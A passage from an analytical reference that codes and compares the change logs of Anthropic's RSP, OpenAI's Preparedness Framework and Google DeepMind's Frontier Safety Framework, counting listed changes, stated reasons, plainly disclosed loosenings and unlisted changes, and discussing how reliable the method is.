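Google DeepMind published its first itemised list nine months after the final text of the code and less than four months after SB 53 took effect. This timing does not show that the law caused the list. Anthropic wrote its most detailed log entry in 2024 and OpenAI published its twelve items in April 2025, before either set of rules existed, so Google DeepMind could have been copying those companies.

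The timing of version 3.0 also counts against a simple legal explanation. Google DeepMind published it in September 2025, seven weeks after the EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect. It described the main changes in a blog post but listed none in the framework document. The document may have had no list because the Commission could not yet enforce the rules, but the dates alone can't show that. California acknowledges in SB 53 that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily. The clearest evidence that law shaped a document is OpenAI's statement that it designed the Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements, but that statement does not cover the company's notes on the Preparedness Framework.

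Regulators have had little time to act, since the European Commission had held its enforcement powers for four months by the start of December 2026. According to the Commission, signatories have set up a taskforce under the AI Office to make sure that companies apply the code consistently. The taskforce could settle how much detail "how and why" requires.

Starting in 2027, California's Attorney General must report every year on what protected employees have disclosed. Those reports will be anonymized and aggregated, so even if an employee reveals an unpublished change to a framework, the public may not learn which company made it.

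## Detail and candour counted version by version

The twelve revisions are enough for a side-by-side count but too few for statistical analysis. A single coder coded them for this reference. The coding covers only the log inside each framework document, because a reader who downloads the policy and looks no further has only that log to go on. Posts and web pages are considered afterwards.

The rules are:

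- A change is one numbered, headed or bulleted item in the log. Where the company wrote ordinary sentences, each separate change in them counts as one. Closing remarks about typos and style don't count.
- A change has a reason if the company explains in the log why it made it. A phrase that only restates the change doesn't count, and neither does one that would fit the opposite change equally well.
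- A loosening is plain if someone who reads only the log could tell that the rule now requires less. The table gives plain loosenings out of all the loosenings in the log. It leaves out changes whose direction is mixed, disputed or unstated.
- The last column records whether a comparison of the texts has turned up any unlisted change.

| Version | Changes in the log | With a reason | Plain loosenings | Redline | Unlisted change found |
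|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSP 2.0 | 11 | 9 | 5 of 6 | No | Yes |
| RSP 2.1 | 2 | 1 | 1 of 1 | No | None known |
| RSP 2.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 of 1 | Yes | None known |
| RSP 3.0 | 0 | 0 | None listed | No | Yes |
| RSP 3.1 | 3 | 0 | None listed | Yes | None known |
| RSP 3.2 | 3 | 0 | None listed | Yes | None known |
| RSP 3.3 | 3 | 0 | 0 of 1 | Yes | None known |
| RSP 3.4 | 5 | 3 | 3 of 4 | Unconfirmed | None known |
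| Preparedness Framework 2 | 12 | 5 | 2 of 3 | No | Yes |
| Frontier Safety Framework 2.0 | 0 | 0 | None listed | No | Possibly |
| Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | 0 | 0 | None listed | No | Yes |
| Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | 6 | 1 | None listed | No | Yes |

The unlisted changes in the RSP are the wider exception for competitors' behaviour in version 2.0 and the removal of nuclear risks and cyber operations from the policy in version 3.0. OpenAI's unlisted changes include the end of independent audits. Google DeepMind did not list the removal of its threshold for autonomous cyberattacks in version 3.0 or the weakening of its promise of an annual update in version 3.1. Version 2.0 of its framework is marked "possibly" because the old testing schedule disappeared in either that version or the next.

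### Coding RSP 3.4 step by step

The count for version 3.4 is five, following Anthropic's own numbering in the log entry, which ends with a line about typos and formatting.

Anthropic gives reasons for only the first three changes: an example for the AI research threshold, the sensitivity of some information for the smaller readership, and thoroughness for the coverage date. On the disclosure of redactions, it writes only that its previous Risk Report already met the standard. That tells readers the rule will take the company little extra work, but not why it adopted the rule. It gives no reason for letting several reviewers share an external review.

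The coder then checks the previous version to decide whether each rule now requires more or less of the company. Finally, the coder sets the old version aside again and rereads the entry alone to see whether the direction of the change is still clear.

| Change in version 3.4 | Reason in the log | Direction | Plain from the log alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research threshold | Yes | Looser | Yes, from the example |
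| Readers of the full Risk Report | Yes | Looser | Yes, from the old rule |
| Coverage date | Yes | Looser | Yes, by inference |
| Disclosure of redactions | No | Tighter | Not applicable |
| Several external reviewers | No | Mildly looser | No |

Four changes loosened the policy, and three of them are clear. The change to the coverage date is the least clear of the three because Anthropic doesn't state the old rule. Readers can infer it from Anthropic's statement that it will no longer have to incorporate very recent developments at short notice.

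A second coder could reasonably score this differently. One who insisted on seeing the old rule would reject the coverage date, giving 2 of 4. One who accepted Anthropic's word "clarifies" for the change to external reviewers would not count it as a loosening, giving 3 of 3.

Finally, the coder checks for a redline, which is unconfirmed for version 3.4, and for unlisted changes.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's log began with a long list of changes with reasons, then gave only a link, then short entries, and then a list with reasons again. This pattern is clearer in the words per change than in the number of changes. Anthropic wrote more than 60 words per change for version 2.0, about 12 for versions 3.2 and 3.3, and about 69 for version 3.4.

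The best-explained single change in the log is in version 2.2, which excluded more insiders from the security standard. Anthropic explained it in 115 words, giving the old rule, the new rule and a separate argument for each kind of danger. That entry has the fewest items of any that lists a change, so ranking the logs by number of items would put it near the bottom.

A long entry doesn't always explain the changes, either. The entry for version 3.1 has 93 words, more than those for versions 3.2 and 3.3 combined, but Anthropic used many of them to assure readers that the changes were mostly clarifications. It attributed the revised threshold to "further discussion" and a wish to "better reflect our underlying intent", reasons that would equally fit a change in the other direction.

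The July entry gives reasons again, but one entry is not enough to show a trend. The three entries before it give no reasons for nine changes. Anthropic was also revising the policy much more often by then, with five versions between late February and early July 2026, whereas the three earlier revisions had taken seven months.

Anthropic's eight entries contain 28 changes, 13 of which were coded as loosening the policy. Anthropic gave reasons for ten of those 13 but for only four of the other 15. It gave none for the three changes in version 3.2, although all of them tightened the policy.

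This pattern is to Anthropic's credit, since loosenings most need defending, and it means that a low count of reasons isn't always a sign of poor candour. But part of the pattern may come from the method. Unexplained changes are harder to classify, so if Anthropic loosened a rule without explaining it, the coder may have recorded the change's direction as unknown. The change to the use of internal feedback in version 3.1 may be an example.

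The same caution applies to how plainly Anthropic describes its loosenings. The log describes ten of the 13 clearly, which is a good record. The three exceptions are the switch to "outcome-focused" safeguards in version 2.0, the weapons threshold in version 3.3 and the shared external reviews in version 3.4. But the 13 don't include the end of the pledge to pause, because Anthropic didn't list it in the log. Version 3.0 has the least informative entry of all, but it doesn't affect this count because the entry lists no changes to judge.

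### OpenAI

OpenAI published one long list of changes, in April 2025, and no later one was found. Its twelve items average about 57 words, close to the average for Anthropic's version 2.0, but a smaller share of them give reasons.

The count of five reasons is the least certain number in the table. Three are clear: OpenAI explained why it removed the "low" and "medium" levels, why it changed how it tests safeguards, and why it gave safety drills a lower priority. The other two are less clear. OpenAI updated its categories "accordingly", which refers to its five criteria, and it created the Research Categories because it believed those areas needed work now. The count could range from three under strict coding to seven if it included the safeguard guidelines and the new reports, since OpenAI describes what each is for.

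OpenAI clearly described two of the three loosenings it listed, the removal of persuasion and the lower priority of the drills. It did not do so for the third, the rule on competitors, which it described as a way of "maintaining responsible safeguards" if another company released a dangerous model. Fortune wrote the next day that OpenAI would even consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. That sentence omits OpenAI's conditions but makes clear that the rule was loosened.

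Outsiders' assessments of version 2 agree with the table where they overlap, since both thezvi and Zach Stein-Perlman found important changes missing from the log. Stein-Perlman viewed the new text itself more favourably. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, he tentatively concludes that the company is thinking more clearly about how tests and safeguards fit together and that the structure makes more sense. But he objects that OpenAI doesn't say how sure it must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The table measures only the log, and a company can publish a clearer policy with an incomplete log.

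By the start of December 2026, more than 19 months had passed since version 2, compared with 16 between the beta and version 2. OpenAI had promised an annual review, which was due by April 2026. The review did not have to produce a new version, but the log has no entry for it.

OpenAI's practices have changed since 2025, though its log has been blank since then. By August 18, 2026, it had introduced sandboxing, network isolation and continuous security testing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. One of the measures it announced in November stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). That figure is more exact than anything in the 2025 log.

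If posts counted as log entries, 2026 would probably be OpenAI's most detailed year. But if OpenAI later dropped a practice it had announced only in a post, there would be no old version of a policy to compare with the new one.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's change log went from a list of dates to six lines describing changes, which is a clear improvement in detail. The lines average 13 words, about the same as Anthropic's shortest entries. The line on the glossary has three words, and the one on merging misalignment with AI research has 26.

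The table shows less progress in candour, with one reason given and no loosenings listed. If a coder counted broad phrases as listings, they would have to add the looser rule on reassessing released models, and the entry would score 0 of 1.

### What changes if other notes count

Scoring only the logs gives lower marks to companies that explain their changes elsewhere. RSP 3.0 would score much better if its announcement post were counted, because Anthropic gives three reasons for the rewrite there. Version 3.1 would go from no reasons to two, because Anthropic wrote on its policy page that readers had found two passages unclear, and those passages correspond to two of the three changes in the log. Counting Google DeepMind's blog post would add three main changes for version 3.0 of its framework.

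The wider count would add no reasons for the six changes in versions 3.2 and 3.3.

Counting posts and web pages would also make the scoring harder to repeat. Companies can edit them, as Google DeepMind did with its post on version 3.0, so two coders working a few months apart might read different texts. A log inside a numbered PDF is much more stable. The best approach is probably to score the log first and add the other notes in a separate column, so that readers can see how much the company left out of the document itself.

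The table also doesn't include Anthropic's record of its Roadmap goals. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the archived goal on internal red-teaming includes a forecast that readers can compare with the result. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, and warned that progress on a research problem was hard to predict. None of the three logs records how confident a company was in a rule before changing it.

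### How far to trust the numbers

The number of changes depends heavily on how a company divides them. Anthropic's log has 14 items for versions 3.1 to 3.4, while its August *Risk Report* describes the changes since the previous report under five headings. One heading covers the threshold for AI research, which has an item in both versions 3.1 and 3.4 of the log, and another combines governance and review changes. The headings don't obviously include the smaller changes, such as the sentence on Anthropic's freedom to pause, but most of the difference comes from how the changes are grouped.

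The same problem affects the table. Version 2.1 of the RSP counts as two changes because Anthropic used two headings, but under them it added a weapons threshold, split the AI research threshold in two, promised to review its thresholds and dropped an older promise. Counting these separately would double the total to four. The last item for version 2.0 would also become four changes. A company could raise its total by splitting items, so the share of changes with a reason is a better measure than the total.

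Weighting the changes by importance would make the share an even better measure, but the coder would have to decide which changes are important, and companies and their critics disagree about that. Each revision also takes up one row, though revisions differ enormously in size.

The table has too few rows to support conclusions about the industry. Eight of the twelve are Anthropic's, so an average across the table would mostly describe one company. OpenAI has a single row, which can't show a trend, and Google DeepMind has only one row with any content.

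The column on unlisted changes partly reflects how much attention each revision received. At least three outsiders wrote about what OpenAI had left out of its log, while small revisions of the RSP have attracted less scrutiny. "None known" is also much weaker evidence for version 2.1 than for version 3.2, which a reader can check against Anthropic's redline. Version 2.1 has no redline, so checking it would mean comparing two complete policies.
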